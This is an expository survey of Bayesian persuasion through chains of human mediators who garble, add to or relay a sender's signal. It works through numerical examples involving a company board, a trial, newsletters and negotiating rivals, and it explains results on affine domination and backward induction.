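The other information may also arrive later. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, adapt an example by Eitan Greenshtein in which it is better to hear the weaker of two tests first. In the company's terms, a project is sound with probability 0.8, one test is right 75% of the time and the other two-thirds of the time. Backing the project pays 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is unsound, while shelving it pays 0.9 if it is sound and 1 if it is unsound. With both results, backing is best only if both are favourable. The engineers can decide after one result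 or pay a small cost to wait for the other. They wait only if the first result is favourable, which happens 65% of the time if the stronger test comes first and 60% if the weaker one does. The final decision is the same in either order, so starting with the weaker test saves money on average. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that one stream of reports is better than another, whatever else a person hears, if and only if it meets the reveal-or-refine condition at every date.

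### Mediators who add evidence

Suppose the chief executive is the 80% mediator, so the team leader's belief after the briefing is 0.26 or 0.74. Suppose also that the team leader has run a test that is independent of the board's evidence and right 80% of the time, and passes on both the briefing and the test result.

| Briefing and test | Engineers' belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| both "yes" | 0.919 | 0.322 |
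| "no", test "yes" | 0.584 | 0.178 |
| "yes", test "no" | 0.416 | 0.178 |
| both "no" | 0.081 | 0.322 |

Beliefs contract at the chief executive's link and spread at the team leader's. The engineers' signal and the board's can no longer be ranked in Blackwell's order. The board's signal is better for guessing the state, with a 90% chance of being right against 80% for the engineers'. But an investment that gains 1 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it is not is worth making only if the belief that the project is sound exceeds 0.909, and the board's signal never produces such a belief. The engineers' beliefs reach 0.919, which makes their signal worth 0.036 for this investment.

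The martingale also changes direction at a link where the mediator passes on everything and adds information. There, the person above expects the belief below to average to their own, whereas along a chain of garblings a person at the bottom expects this of the beliefs above. Someone who knows only that the briefing was "yes" holds a belief of 0.74, and the engineers' beliefs after that briefing average 0.644 × 0.919 + 0.356 × 0.416 = 0.74.

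If we don't know what evidence the mediators have, any list of belief distributions is possible as long as each one averages to the prior, because a mediator who learned the state could produce any of them.

Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, find that private information cannot raise the receiver's expected payoff when the sender communicates it. When a mediator communicates it, the receiver gains only if the information scores above zero on a measure of accuracy that they propose.

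### Adding evidence in turn

People who add evidence for their own purposes affect what others disclose. Wu's *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (2018) adds a defence attorney to Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial example. The prosecutor designs an investigation, the attorney sees the result and designs a second investigation, and the judge sees both results.

Without the attorney, the prosecutor's best plan leaves the judge at a belief of exactly 0.5 for 60% of defendants. The attorney can respond with a further investigation that nearly always leaves the judge just below 0.5 and occasionally proves guilt, so almost everyone goes free. The prosecutor could instead build a stronger case that brings the judge to a belief μ above 0.5 with probability 0.3/μ. The attorney's investigation then leads to a conviction with probability 2μ − 1. The overall conviction rate is 0.3 × (2 − 1/μ), which is 22.5%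 at μ = 0.8 and is highest at μ = 1. The prosecutor therefore reveals the truth and convicts the guilty 30%.

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, analyse any number of senders who add evidence in turn. Each sender can split the belief left by earlier evidence into any distribution of beliefs with the same average. A belief is *stable* if none of the remaining senders wants to split it further. We find the stable beliefs by working backwards from the last sender, removing at each stage the beliefs that the current sender would rather split. The first sender may as well choose a distribution over stable beliefs, after which the others add nothing. The later senders still affect what the first sender discloses, because they could split any belief that isn't stable.

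Adding a sender who moves first can only shrink the set of stable beliefs, so the outcome does not become less informative, and with two states it is at least as informative as before. Adding a sender who moves last can reduce information, even though this sender can only add evidence. In an example from Li and Norman, the prior is 0.8, and a sender acting alone would leave the receiver at 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. A second sender who speaks last would split a belief of 1/2 into 0 and 2/3, which the first sender wants to avoid. The first sender therefore leaves the receiver at 2/3 or 1, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the second sender adds nothing. The new distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the original.

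### Adding against obfuscating

In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) compare a second speaker who can only add information with one who can only garble what the first speaker revealed. An accuser speaks first and a respondent second, and both commit to their rules in advance. Citizens then choose a side according to their expected value of the state.

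A respondent who obfuscates cannot leave the audience better informed than one who adds information, unless the two outcomes give both speakers the same payoffs. Let D be the outcome when the respondent adds and O the outcome when the respondent garbles, and suppose O is more informative than D. The respondent could have moved from D to O by adding, or from O to D by garbling, but did neither, so the two outcomes must be equally good for the respondent. Anything more informative than O is also more informative than D, so a respondent who would not add to D would not add to O. By the same reasoning, a respondent who would not garble O would not garble D. The accuser could therefore have had either outcome in either debate, and must be indifferent too.

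The result does not rule out that the two outcomes are incomparable. But when one speaker's gain is always the other's loss, adding information leads to full disclosure and obfuscating it leads to none, whatever the prior. If Wu's attorney stood between the prosecutor and the judge and could only garble, the attorney would suppress everything, so the judge's belief would stay at 0.3 and the judge would acquit everyone.

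Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that half of this result holds in each of two other cases. If a minority party gains more from extra support than its opponent loses, as they assume of democracies, obfuscation still leads to no disclosure. In the reverse case, which they associate with authoritarian regimes, adding still leads to full disclosure. Both political interpretations depend on the assumed payoffs and on speakers keeping to prepared scripts.

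### Paying someone to gather the evidence

A mediator's employer may not see what evidence the mediator gathers. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) study a mediator who privately chooses a costly signal. The receiver sees the signal's result unaltered, and the employer can base payment only on what the receiver then does.

Suppose the receiver approves or rejects a project, and the mediator cares only about money and earns more for an approval. If the receiver's belief at approval were above the break-even point, the mediator could switch to a less informative signal that lumps some of the rejected cases in with the approved ones, which would cost less and win more approvals. The mediator therefore gathers just enough evidence to bring the receiver to the break-even point, or none if the receiver would approve anyway. The receiver would do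 equally well without this evidence. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues contrast their model with one by Whitmeyer and Zhang, in which payment can depend on both the report and the true state, and efficient learning is possible.

### Two routes to the same receiver

Suppose instead that the board gives its message, which is correct 90% of the time, to both the chief executive and a finance manager. Each relays it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Engineers who hear both get matching reports 68% of the time and then assign probability 0.853 to the reported state. When the reports conflict, they cancel out. The chance of guessing the state correctly is still 0.74, as with one mediator, but some decisions improve. With three such mediators the chance rises to 0.82. Adding more brings it closer to 0.9 but never above it, because they all relay the same message.

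Two routes can do much more if people can also talk back. Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust Communication on Networks*, study when a network can achieve everything that direct conversation would, whatever the mediators want and even if one of them misreports at each stage. Their senders do not commit to a reporting rule. If the sender and receiver have no direct link, the network can do this exactly when it has two paths between them with no mediator in common. Otherwise, a single mediator controls everything that gets through.

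Taking the majority of several reports can fail. With three routes and two managers on each, the board might send m, the first manager on route 1 might change it to m′, and the second manager on route 2 might change it to m″. The engineers would then hear m′, m″ and m. They would hear exactly the same reports if the board had sent m′, the first manager on route 3 had changed it to m, and the second manager on route 2 had changed it to m″. No rule for reading the three reports can be right in both cases. Five routes would be enough, because two changes can alter only two of the reports.

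A small scheme shows how two routes can be enough when only one manager cheats. It requires that each manager can write to the board and the engineers at once, which Laclau and colleagues allow.

1. The chief executive and the finance manager each send a random six-digit number to the board and the engineers together. Neither manager sees the other's number.
2. The board gives both managers its message.
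3. Each manager repeats the message in a note to the board and the engineers together. If the notes agree, the engineers believe them.
4. If the notes differ, the board knows who cheated. It gives the cheat's number to the honest manager, who passes it to the engineers.

The honest manager could only have learned the other manager's number from the board, so the engineers know whom to believe. A cheat who wanted to accuse the honest manager would have to guess a number, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Like the coin, the numbers make another message informative, although they carry no information about the project.

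The scheme fails if the honest manager of step 3 cheats in step 4. Guarding against different cheaters at different stages takes much longer. In Laclau and colleagues' example, their protocol needs 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings.

### One mediator and several receivers

A mediator who writes for several audiences can use coin tosses to tell them different things. Suppose a company has a red, a blue and a green newsletter, and each of three teams reads a different pair. To send a private yes-or-no message to the team that reads red and blue, the editor prints a coin toss in red and the sum of the message and the toss, modulo 2, in blue. Each of the other teams sees only one of the two numbers and learns nothing about the message from it. With fresh coin tosses, the editor can do the same for each of the other teams.

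This is *secret sharing*, a technique from cryptography. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show that the editor is limited only by teams that read everything another team reads. Such a team is always Blackwell more informed than the other. If there are no such pairs, the editor can do as well as with a private channel to each team. Ten newsletters are enough for 252 teams if each team reads a different set of five. Unlike in the diamond hierarchy, where the belief distributions were fixed in advance and no signals could produce them, the editor here chooses the beliefs, constrained only by the reading lists.

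A mediator who has to speak publicly, to people with information of their own, has less freedom. Lagziel and Lehrer (2025), in *Constrained Mediation*, give the example of two opponents, here called East and West, who can each attack or sign a peace treaty. Four situations are equally likely:

| Stronger side | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| East | West only |
| West | West only |
| East | East only |
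| West | East only |

A side attacks if it knows it is stronger and is willing to sign a treaty if it knows it is weaker. A side that doesn't know is willing to sign only if it thinks its chance of being stronger is at most 1/3. Without a mediator it puts this chance at 1/2, so the two sides never sign a treaty.

The mediator knows which side is stronger but not which side is uninformed. A public message that would lower an uninformed East's estimate of its chance of being stronger to 1/3 would raise an uninformed West's to 2/3, so no single message can make both sides willing to sign when uninformed. The mediator's best plan is a public signal that names the stronger side correctly two-thirds of the time. If a side that is indifferent about signing does sign, this plan produces a treaty one time in six. A mediator who also knew which side was uninformed could produce one a quarter of the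 time.

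## Mediators who choose their garbling after seeing the sender's plan

Most of the mediators so far have used a fixed garbling. The suppressor hides half of the bad news whatever the board plans to report. A chief executive with a stake in the project would instead hide more when the board's reports were likely to get the project cancelled, and the board would plan its reports with that in mind.

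Arieli and colleagues study this as a game with a fixed order of moves. The sender goes first and commits to a signal. The first mediator sees which signal the sender has chosen, but no message yet, and commits to a garbling. The second mediator sees both rules and commits to another garbling, and so on down the line. Only then does the state arise and a message travel to the receiver, who knows every rule and acts on the last message. Each player predicts how the players further down would respond to any choice, including choices nobody expects. Game theorists call the result a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. (In Kosenko's model, the sender and the mediator choose at the same time.)

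The players care about the receiver's action and the state. Since the action depends only on the receiver's belief q, we can write each player's expected payoff as a function v(q), called the player's *indirect utility*. The prosecutor's indirect utility is 0 if the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The sender picks a distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, and each mediator in turn either keeps the distribution or replaces it with a mean-preserving contraction. Each player's payoff is the average of their own v over the distribution that reaches the receiver.

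### The sender alone

Without a mediator, the sender can produce any belief distribution that averages to the prior, so the problem is to find the one with the highest average v. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve it graphically. They plot v against the receiver's belief and join every pair of points on the graph with a straight line. If the sender splits the prior into beliefs q₁ and q₂, the average payoff is the height at the prior of the line joining the points at q₁ and q₂. The upper edge of all these lines is the *concavification* of v, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. Its height at the prior is the sender's best payoff.

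The prosecutor's v jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, which is the 60% conviction rate. The sender should reveal nothing if v is concave, because no line rises above the graph, and everything if v is convex.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that two features of the trial hold generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that it is right, as the judge is when acquitting. When the receiver is uncertain, the sender has brought the receiver's belief to a point of effective indifference between two actions, as with the judge when convicting.

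### One mediator

Suppose a supervisor sits between the prosecutor and the judge and can suppress or blur results but cannot investigate. The supervisor gains 1 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, loses 4 if the judge convicts an innocent one, and gets 0 from an acquittal. If the defendant is guilty with probability q, a conviction is worth q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4 to the supervisor on average, so the supervisor prefers conviction to acquittal only if q is above 0.8. The judge still convicts whenever q is at least 0.5.

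If the prosecutor runs the usual investigation, the supervisor receives results that would move the judge's belief to 0 or 0.5. Passing them on gives the supervisor an expected payoff of 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9. Suppressing every result leaves the judge's belief at 0.3, so the judge acquits everyone and the supervisor gets 0. The supervisor therefore suppresses the results. The usual investigation, which is the prosecutor's best plan when there is no supervisor, produces no convictions when there is a supervisor.

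The prosecutor needs a plan that the supervisor would choose to pass on. Arieli and colleagues identify such plans with a condition on the beliefs they produce. Beliefs q₁, …, q_k are *affine dominating* for the mediator if, for all weights α₁, …, α_k that are not negative and sum to 1,

α₁v_M(q₁) + … + α_k v_M(q_k) ≥ v_M(α₁q₁ + … + α_k q_k),

where v_M is the mediator's indirect utility. With two states and two beliefs, this means that the straight line joining the two points on the mediator's graph is nowhere below the graph between them.

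A mediator passes on such beliefs unchanged because no garbling raises its expected payoff. After any garbling, each of the receiver's beliefs is an average of beliefs the mediator could have passed on. By the condition, the mediator's payoff at this average is at most the average of its payoffs at the original beliefs. Averaging over all the messages preserves this inequality.

Conversely, suppose the graph is above the line at some belief between q₁ and q₂. The mediator can gain by merging a small share of the two messages, in the proportions that average to that belief, and passing on the rest. Some merging is possible however rare either message is, so we can tell whether a single mediator will garble from which beliefs can arise, without knowing their probabilities.

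In the trial, suppose the results leave the judge with a belief of either 0 or some q of at least 0.5. The supervisor's payoffs at these beliefs are 0 and 5q − 4. Just below 0.5 the judge acquits and the supervisor's payoff is still 0, so the line between the two points must not fall below 0, or the supervisor would gain by garbling. This requires q ≥ 0.8. The prosecutor therefore chooses the beliefs 0 and 0.8, and the judge convicts with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At 0.8 the judge strictly prefers to convict, while the supervisor is indifferent between conviction and acquittal. The judge reaches the right verdict 92.5% of the time, up from 70%.

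Theorem 3.2 of Arieli and colleagues shows that, in general, the sender's best payoff with one mediator is a *constrained concavification*. We draw lines between points on the sender's graph as before, but only between beliefs that are affine dominating for the mediator. The best payoff is the greatest height these lines reach above the prior. The sender never needs more messages than there are states.

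The proof starts from a version of the *revelation principle*, by which the sender may as well do all the garbling. Suppose that in some equilibrium the mediator garbles the sender's signal and the receiver ends up with belief distribution ν. If the sender produced ν directly, the mediator could choose only among contractions of ν. All of these were available before, when the mediator preferred ν, so the mediator passes ν on unchanged. The limit on the number of messages follows because whether the mediator garbles depends only on which beliefs are possible. Given a set of beliefs that the mediator won't garble, the sender can shift probability freely among them as long as they average to the prior, and the best way of doing so uses at most as many beliefs as there are states.

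A single mediator can never raise the sender's payoff, because it only removes lines from the drawing. A mediator with a constant payoff removes none, so the sender gets the payoff that Kamenica and Gentzkow found. When the mediator's payoff is always the opposite of the sender's (v_M = −v_S), it removes every line that would help the sender so, by the condition, splitting the prior never gives the sender more than silence does. This agrees with Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's finding that obfuscation by a direct opponent leaves the audience uninformed.

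In Arieli and colleagues' example, the sender alone would split a prior of 1/2 into beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. The mediator would garble this split because the mediator's graph rises above the line between the two beliefs. Some other pairs are safe from garbling. A belief of 0.15 can be paired only with beliefs up to 0.29 or from 0.87 upwards. The sender's best safe pair is 0.14 and 0.8. With a prior of 1/2, the higher belief arises with probability 0.36/0.66 ≈ 0.545. The sender would like to raise the lower belief above 0.14, but then the mediator would merge messages. The same pair is best for every prior between 0.3 and 0.8. Outside that range, the sender does best to reveal nothing.

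### A receiver who garbles for want of attention

A receiver can also act as the mediator. Suppose the board tells the engineers everything, but absorbing it takes effort. They will absorb some of it and ignore the rest, and what they absorb is a garbling of what the board said. We can treat such a receiver as two people with the same payoff, a mediator who decides how much to absorb and a receiver who acts on it.

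Suppose the engineers earn 1 for correctly guessing whether the project is sound, the prior is 1/2, and the effort of reaching a belief at distance d from 1/2 lowers their payoff by 2d². Beliefs of 1/2 ± d then give them an expected payoff of 1/2 + d − 2d², which is highest at d = 0.25. If the board reveals the truth, they study the report only closely enough to reach a belief of 0.25 or 0.75, and they guess right 75% of the time. The beliefs 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d are affine dominating for them when d is at most 0.25. If the board cares only about correct guesses and not about the engineers' effort, no report it writes can raise their accuracy above 75%.

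Withholding information would not help this board. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that revealing everything to an inattentive person is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue to learn about. When there are several, a well-meaning sender may do better to omit some information so that the receiver attends to the rest. A board worried about a safety fault might keep the budget out of its briefing. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) builds on this framework and treats quadratic payoffs, for which one can fully describe the information that an inattentive receiver will absorb without discarding any.

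Arieli and colleagues prove Theorem 3.2 with arguments similar to those of Lipnowski and colleagues, and the affine-domination condition works the same way in both settings. However, an inattentive receiver's "mediator" shares the receiver's interests, while the chief executive or the prosecutor's supervisor may not.

### A second mediator can protect the message

With two mediators, beliefs that are affine dominating for both are safe, but they are not the only safe ones. The first mediator may want to garble but choose not to because of what the second mediator would do next.

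Arieli and colleagues show this with a prior of 1/2 and a sender who wants the receiver to be certain. Their first mediator, acting alone, would turn a fully revealing report into a belief of 0.25 with probability 2/3 and a belief of 1 with probability 1/3. The following payoffs fit their description, with each player's payoff falling steeply to zero on either side of the beliefs listed.

| Receiver's belief | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
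|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First mediator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second mediator | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first mediator earns 1/2 on average by passing on the truth and 1 by garbling it into beliefs of 0.25 and 1. If no other mediator followed, the first mediator would garble, and the sender could get at most 1/3 from any signal.

The second mediator changes this because it would suppress a signal that produces beliefs of 0.25 and 1. Passing that signal on would earn it 1/3, while suppressing it and leaving the receiver's belief at 0.5 would earn it 0.9. The first mediator would then get nothing. No garbling that the second mediator would pass on unchanged gives the first mediator more than 1/2, so the first mediator passes on the truth. The second mediator earns the most when the receiver is certain, so it passes on the truth too, and the sender earns 1.

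Mahzoon (2022) independently analysed the same game in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* and stresses how much the order of the mediators matters. We can see this in the trial by adding a deputy who, like the prosecutor, always wants a conviction.

If the deputy comes before the supervisor, the prosecutor again chooses beliefs of 0 and 0.8. The deputy would like to mix in some exonerating results to get more convictions, but that would push the higher belief below 0.8, and the supervisor would then suppress everything. The deputy therefore changes nothing, and the judge convicts 37.5% of defendants. If the deputy comes after the supervisor, the deputy would turn any useful evidence into convictions at a belief of 0.5. The supervisor would lose 1.5 on average from each such conviction, so the supervisor suppresses the evidence before the deputy can see it, and the judge convicts nobody. The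 prosecutor, the deputy and the judge are all worse off than in the first order, and the supervisor gets 0 either way.

Mahzoon finds the same pattern whenever there are two states and the receiver chooses between two actions. However many mediators there are, a few *pivotal* ones determine how much information gets through, and the relative position of two particular players can determine whether any does. Players must respect the wishes of any pivotal mediator who comes later. A receiver who could add one mediator at the end of the chain, whom Mahzoon calls the vice president, would therefore choose someone whose views constrain everyone earlier. In the trial with the deputy last, adding another person with the supervisor's views after the deputy restores the beliefs to 0 and 0.8.

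### The general rule

To find out what gets through a line of n mediators, we work backwards from the last. Let Mₙ₊₁ be the set of all belief distributions. For each mediator i, from n down to 1, let Mᵢ be the set of distributions μ such that

- μ belongs to Mᵢ₊₁, and
- no contraction of μ that also belongs to Mᵢ₊₁ gives mediator i a higher average payoff than μ.

Mᵢ contains the distributions that mediator i and every later mediator would pass on unchanged. The second condition excludes contractions outside Mᵢ₊₁ because a later mediator would garble them further, so mediator i can't get them to the receiver.

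By Theorem 4.2 of Arieli and colleagues, the sender's best payoff is the highest average of v_S over the distributions in M₁ that average to the prior. The sender chooses the best of these distributions, and all the mediators pass it on.

Part of the proof shows that only distributions in M₁ can reach the receiver. Suppose one outside M₁ did. Since it is in Mₙ₊₁, there is a mediator i for whom it is in Mᵢ₊₁ but not in Mᵢ. This mediator prefers some contraction of it that is in Mᵢ₊₁. The distribution that reaches the receiver is a contraction of what mediator i received, so the preferred one is too, and mediator i could have produced it with a single garbling. Every later mediator would have passed it on. Mediator i therefore did not choose the best available garbling, which is impossible in equilibrium.

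Li and Norman's method for senders who add evidence also works backwards, but it removes individual beliefs, because such a sender can decide separately what to do at each belief. A garbling merges different beliefs, so whether a given garbling is possible depends on how often each belief arises. This is why the sets Mᵢ contain whole distributions.

Arieli and colleagues point out that both methods solve the same kind of game. Players take turns moving a token over a set of positions in one permitted direction, and everyone's payoff depends on where it ends up. In a signal chain, the token starts at full knowledge of the state and can move only towards less information, while in Li and Norman's game it starts at the prior and can move only towards more information. In either game, the first player may as well move the token straight to a position where everyone else will leave it.

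### Why two messages may not be enough

With more than one mediator, the sender may need more messages than there are states. Arieli and colleagues' example has two states, two mediators, and a prior of 0.25. The payoffs, in convenient units, are as follows.

- The sender earns 1 if the receiver's belief is 0.5, a small amount s if it is 0.25, and nothing if it is 0 or 1.
- The first mediator earns 6 if the belief is 1, 1 if it is 0.25, and nothing if it is 0 or 0.5.
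- The second mediator is equally happy with beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and less happy with anything between them.

Without mediators, the sender would produce beliefs of 0 and 0.5, each half the time, and earn 1/2. The first mediator would merge the two messages, leave the receiver's belief at 0.25, and earn 1.

We begin with the second mediator, whose payoff curve is convex between 0 and 0.5 and again between 0.5 and 1. It gains nothing by merging beliefs within the same half, or by merging 0, 0.5 and 1 with one another. M₂ therefore contains the distributions that stay within [0, 0.5], those that stay within [0.5, 1], and those that use only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. The second mediator would garble any other distribution.

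Next we check which distributions the first mediator would pass on unchanged. No distribution within [0.5, 1] can average to the prior. The first mediator would pass on a distribution within [0, 0.5] only if it leaves the receiver at 0.25 for certain, and would otherwise merge some or all of its beliefs into 0.25. That leaves the distributions on 0, 0.5 and 1. If the belief is 1 with probability b, passing the distribution on gives the first mediator 6b. The best alternative that the second mediator would leave unchanged is to suppress everything, which gives 1, so b must be at least 1/6.

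The sender wants the belief to be 0.5 as often as possible. If the belief is 0.5 with probability a, 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.5a + b = 0.25, so a = 0.5 − 2b. The smallest permitted b is 1/6, so the optimal distribution is 0 with probability 2/3, 0.5 with probability 1/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. It gives the sender 1/6, which is better than silence if s is below 1/6.

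The sender reveals the truth in a sixth of cases only to keep the first mediator from suppressing the message. The only two-message plan that the mediators let through is full disclosure, which moves the receiver's belief to 0 or 1 and earns the sender nothing. Arieli and colleagues write that no two-message plan of this kind gets past the mediators, which overlooks full disclosure, but their conclusion stands. A sender restricted to two messages would do best to reveal nothing and earn s, which can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 1/6.

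The second mediator's presence matters here as well. A first mediator who was last in line would respond to the optimal distribution by merging the 0.5 message with some of the 0 messages to reach 0.25. The receiver would then believe 0, 0.25 or 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the first mediator would earn 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. But the second mediator dislikes a belief of 0.25. Merging all the cases at 0.25 with all those at 1 gives exactly 0.5, so the receiver would end up at 0 or 0.5, each half of the time, and the first mediator would earn nothing. (Arieli and colleagues describe this response as a completely uninformative signal. That would leave the receiver at 0.25, where the first mediator still earns 1.)

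The permitted distributions form two separate pieces, silence and the family with b of at least 1/6. The best plan can be in either piece, depending on s. With one mediator, it was enough to check which beliefs can arise, but here the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1 are safe or unsafe depending on their probabilities.

### Mediators who don't care

In the last example, the first mediator earns 1 whether it passes on the optimal distribution or suppresses it. The solution assumes that a mediator who cannot strictly gain by garbling passes the message on. Arieli and colleagues explain that without this rule, subgame perfection permits some strange equilibria.

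Suppose the sender still wants certainty and the first mediator still prefers beliefs of 0.25 and 1, but the second mediator now has no stake in the outcome. The second mediator could pass on the full truth and suppress anything less, and would have no reason to abandon this policy because every outcome gives the same payoff. The first mediator would then get 1/2 from passing on the truth and 0 from anything else, and so would pass on the truth. Under this policy, an indifferent second mediator would have the same effect as one who strongly prefers certainty.

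Arieli and colleagues rule this out by requiring every mediator to pass on the message unchanged unless some garbling is strictly better. An indifferent mediator can then be dropped from the chain. For the same reason, they require the receiver's action to depend only on the receiver's belief, so that a receiver who is indifferent between two actions cannot use the choice to punish a mediator for an earlier decision. With one mediator, they could have avoided threats by indifferent players by considering only the equilibrium that is best for the sender. That would not be enough with two, because the sender may benefit from a threat against the first mediator.

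Ties also affect whether an equilibrium exists. A receiver with only a few actions switches abruptly between them, so the other players' payoffs jump. A mediator might then want to bring the receiver's belief as close as possible to the switching point without reaching it, but no closest belief exists. Arieli and colleagues handle such cases by letting each player fall short of the best payoff by a small amount ε. Mahzoon instead assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the last mediator prefers.

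### When the line branches

The rule that the sender may as well do all the garbling can fail once the signal chain branches. In Arieli and colleagues' counterexample, a sender makes one public report to two mediators, who each brief a different receiver. The prior is 1/2. The sender earns the maximum of 2 if the first receiver's final belief is always 0 or 0.75 and the second's is always 0.25 or 1.

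The sender can achieve this with a report that gives both mediators a belief of 0, 0.5 or 1, each a third of the time. The first mediator prefers to merge 0.5 with 1, which gives 0.75, and the second prefers to merge 0 with 0.5, which gives 0.25. Both garblings are the ones the sender wants.

No report that the mediators pass on unchanged could do this, because both receivers would then hold the same belief. A report with two messages also fails. The first receiver can hold belief 0 only if some message proves that the state is 0, and the second can hold belief 1 only if some message proves that the state is 1. A two-message report that met both conditions would reveal the state completely, and both mediators would then pass it on unchanged.

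To check that merging is the first mediator's best response, Arieli and colleagues use a method due to Dworczak and Martini. The convex function that equals 1 − q up to q = 0.5 and 2q − 0.5 after that is never below the first mediator's payoff. A garbling cannot raise the average of a convex function, so the mediator can earn at most this function's average over the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1, which is (1 + 0.5 + 1.5)/3 = 1. Merging 0.5 with 1 earns that maximum, since the mediator's payoff is 1 at both of the resulting beliefs, 0 and 0.75. The argument for the second mediator is symmetric.

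If the sender could write to each mediator privately, this example would split into two separate chains, because the sender's payoff is the sum of one part from each receiver. Theorem 3.2 would solve each chain.

### How many messages, and how to compute them

Arieli and colleagues leave open whether a finite number of messages is always enough for the sender when there are two or more mediators, even with only two states.

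Mahzoon answers the question for a receiver with finitely many actions. If two messages lead to the same action, merging them changes nobody's payoff and leaves the mediators with fewer garblings to choose from. The sender therefore needs at most one message per action, whatever the number of mediators. In the trial, where the judge can only convict or acquit, two messages always suffice. In the example with a prior of 0.25, the sender needs three beliefs only if the receiver has at least three actions. The question remains open for receivers who can adjust their action continuously, such as an analyst who announces a probability. Arieli and colleagues' main theorems cover this case.

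Their other question is whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the sender's best payoff. Standard methods rely on the set of permitted plans being convex, and M₁ need not be. Zabarnyi noted in November 2026 that earlier papers on persuasion through chains do not deal with computation. Zabarnyi's results are for the supplier selling to a hierarchy of managers, who do not garble anything. If the supplier's payoff depends only on how many managers buy, an efficient algorithm finds the best plan. If each extra purchase is worth more when more managers are already buying, finding the best plan is NP-hard, even when every company is a chain of only three managers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required. An efficient algorithm can still guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff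 if the hierarchies have few levels.

These results don't settle the question for mediators, because the difficulty in Zabarnyi's problem comes from combining the decisions of many managers. A signal chain has only one receiver, and M₁ is hard to describe because it depends on how each mediator would respond to plans that the sender never uses.

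## When a mediator's garbling makes the sender reveal more

If the sender's signal is fixed, garbling it cannot help the receiver. But a sender who expects a garbling may choose a different signal, and the receiver can end up knowing more than without the mediator. This happened to the judge when the supervisor could see the prosecutor's plan and react to it. A mediator's noise can also lead the sender to reveal more when the mediator cannot react, or when the sender cannot commit to a plan.

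### Choosing rules without seeing the other's

In Kosenko's game, the sender and the mediator choose their rules at the same time. Each correctly predicts the other's rule in equilibrium, but neither can respond if the other deviates. As before, the receiver knows both rules.

Kosenko's first example has two states and a prior of 0.3. Without the mediator, the sender would leave the receiver with a belief of 0.2 or 0.5. With the mediator, the belief is about 0.17 or 0.955. The old beliefs both lie between the new ones, so the old distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the new one, and the mediator makes no receiver worse off.

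Some simple payoffs reproduce these beliefs. Suppose the board is the sender, the chief executive is the mediator, and any belief not listed gives a payoff of zero.

| Engineers' belief | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's payoff | 10 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Chief executive's payoff | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Without the chief executive, the board would induce beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5 and earn 11. That plan fails here because the chief executive would earn 1 by suppressing the signal and nothing by passing it on.

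There is an equilibrium in which the board tells the whole truth and the chief executive garbles it:

| G | hears "yes" | hears "no" |
|---|---|---|
| sends "yes" | 0.527 | 0.0106 |
| sends "no" | 0.473 | 0.9894 |

Engineers who hear "yes" believe the project is sound with probability 0.158 / (0.158 + 0.0074) = 0.955. After a "no" they believe it is sound with probability 0.17. The chief executive earns 2, the maximum, so has no reason to change the rule.

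The board earns 10. To earn more, it would have to move the engineers' belief to 0.2 or 0.5 at least some of the time. Whatever the board reports, the engineers receive a "yes" with a probability between 0.0106 and 0.527. As with the butterfly of feasible beliefs, we can check whether each pair of beliefs is feasible by calculating how often the engineers would have to receive a "yes".

| Beliefs the board might want | "Yes" if sound | "Yes" if unsound | Obstacle |
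|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.238 | 0.556 is too high |
| 0.17 and 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.281 | 0.657 is too high |
| 0.2 and 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 is too low |

Swapping the meanings of the two words doesn't help the board, because a "yes" would then have to arrive for more than 70% of unsound projects. The board's other options lead the engineers to only one belief that gives the board any payoff. The best of these options brings the engineers to a belief of 0.2 with probability 0.866, for a payoff of 9.5. Telling the truth is therefore the board's best response.

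Under the board's own plan, the engineers would guess the state correctly 70% of the time, no better than if they had heard nothing. With the chief executive as mediator, they guess correctly 85% of the time. The board is worse off with the mediator, consistent with Kosenko's finding that the sender never gains from one.

### Which mediators help

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. If the board tells the truth, the chief executive, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. The chief executive will choose the one they prefer. That choice is an equilibrium outcome if the board prefers no other distribution that the resulting link allows. The engineers gain if the chief executive's two beliefs lie on either side of the two that the board would have chosen.

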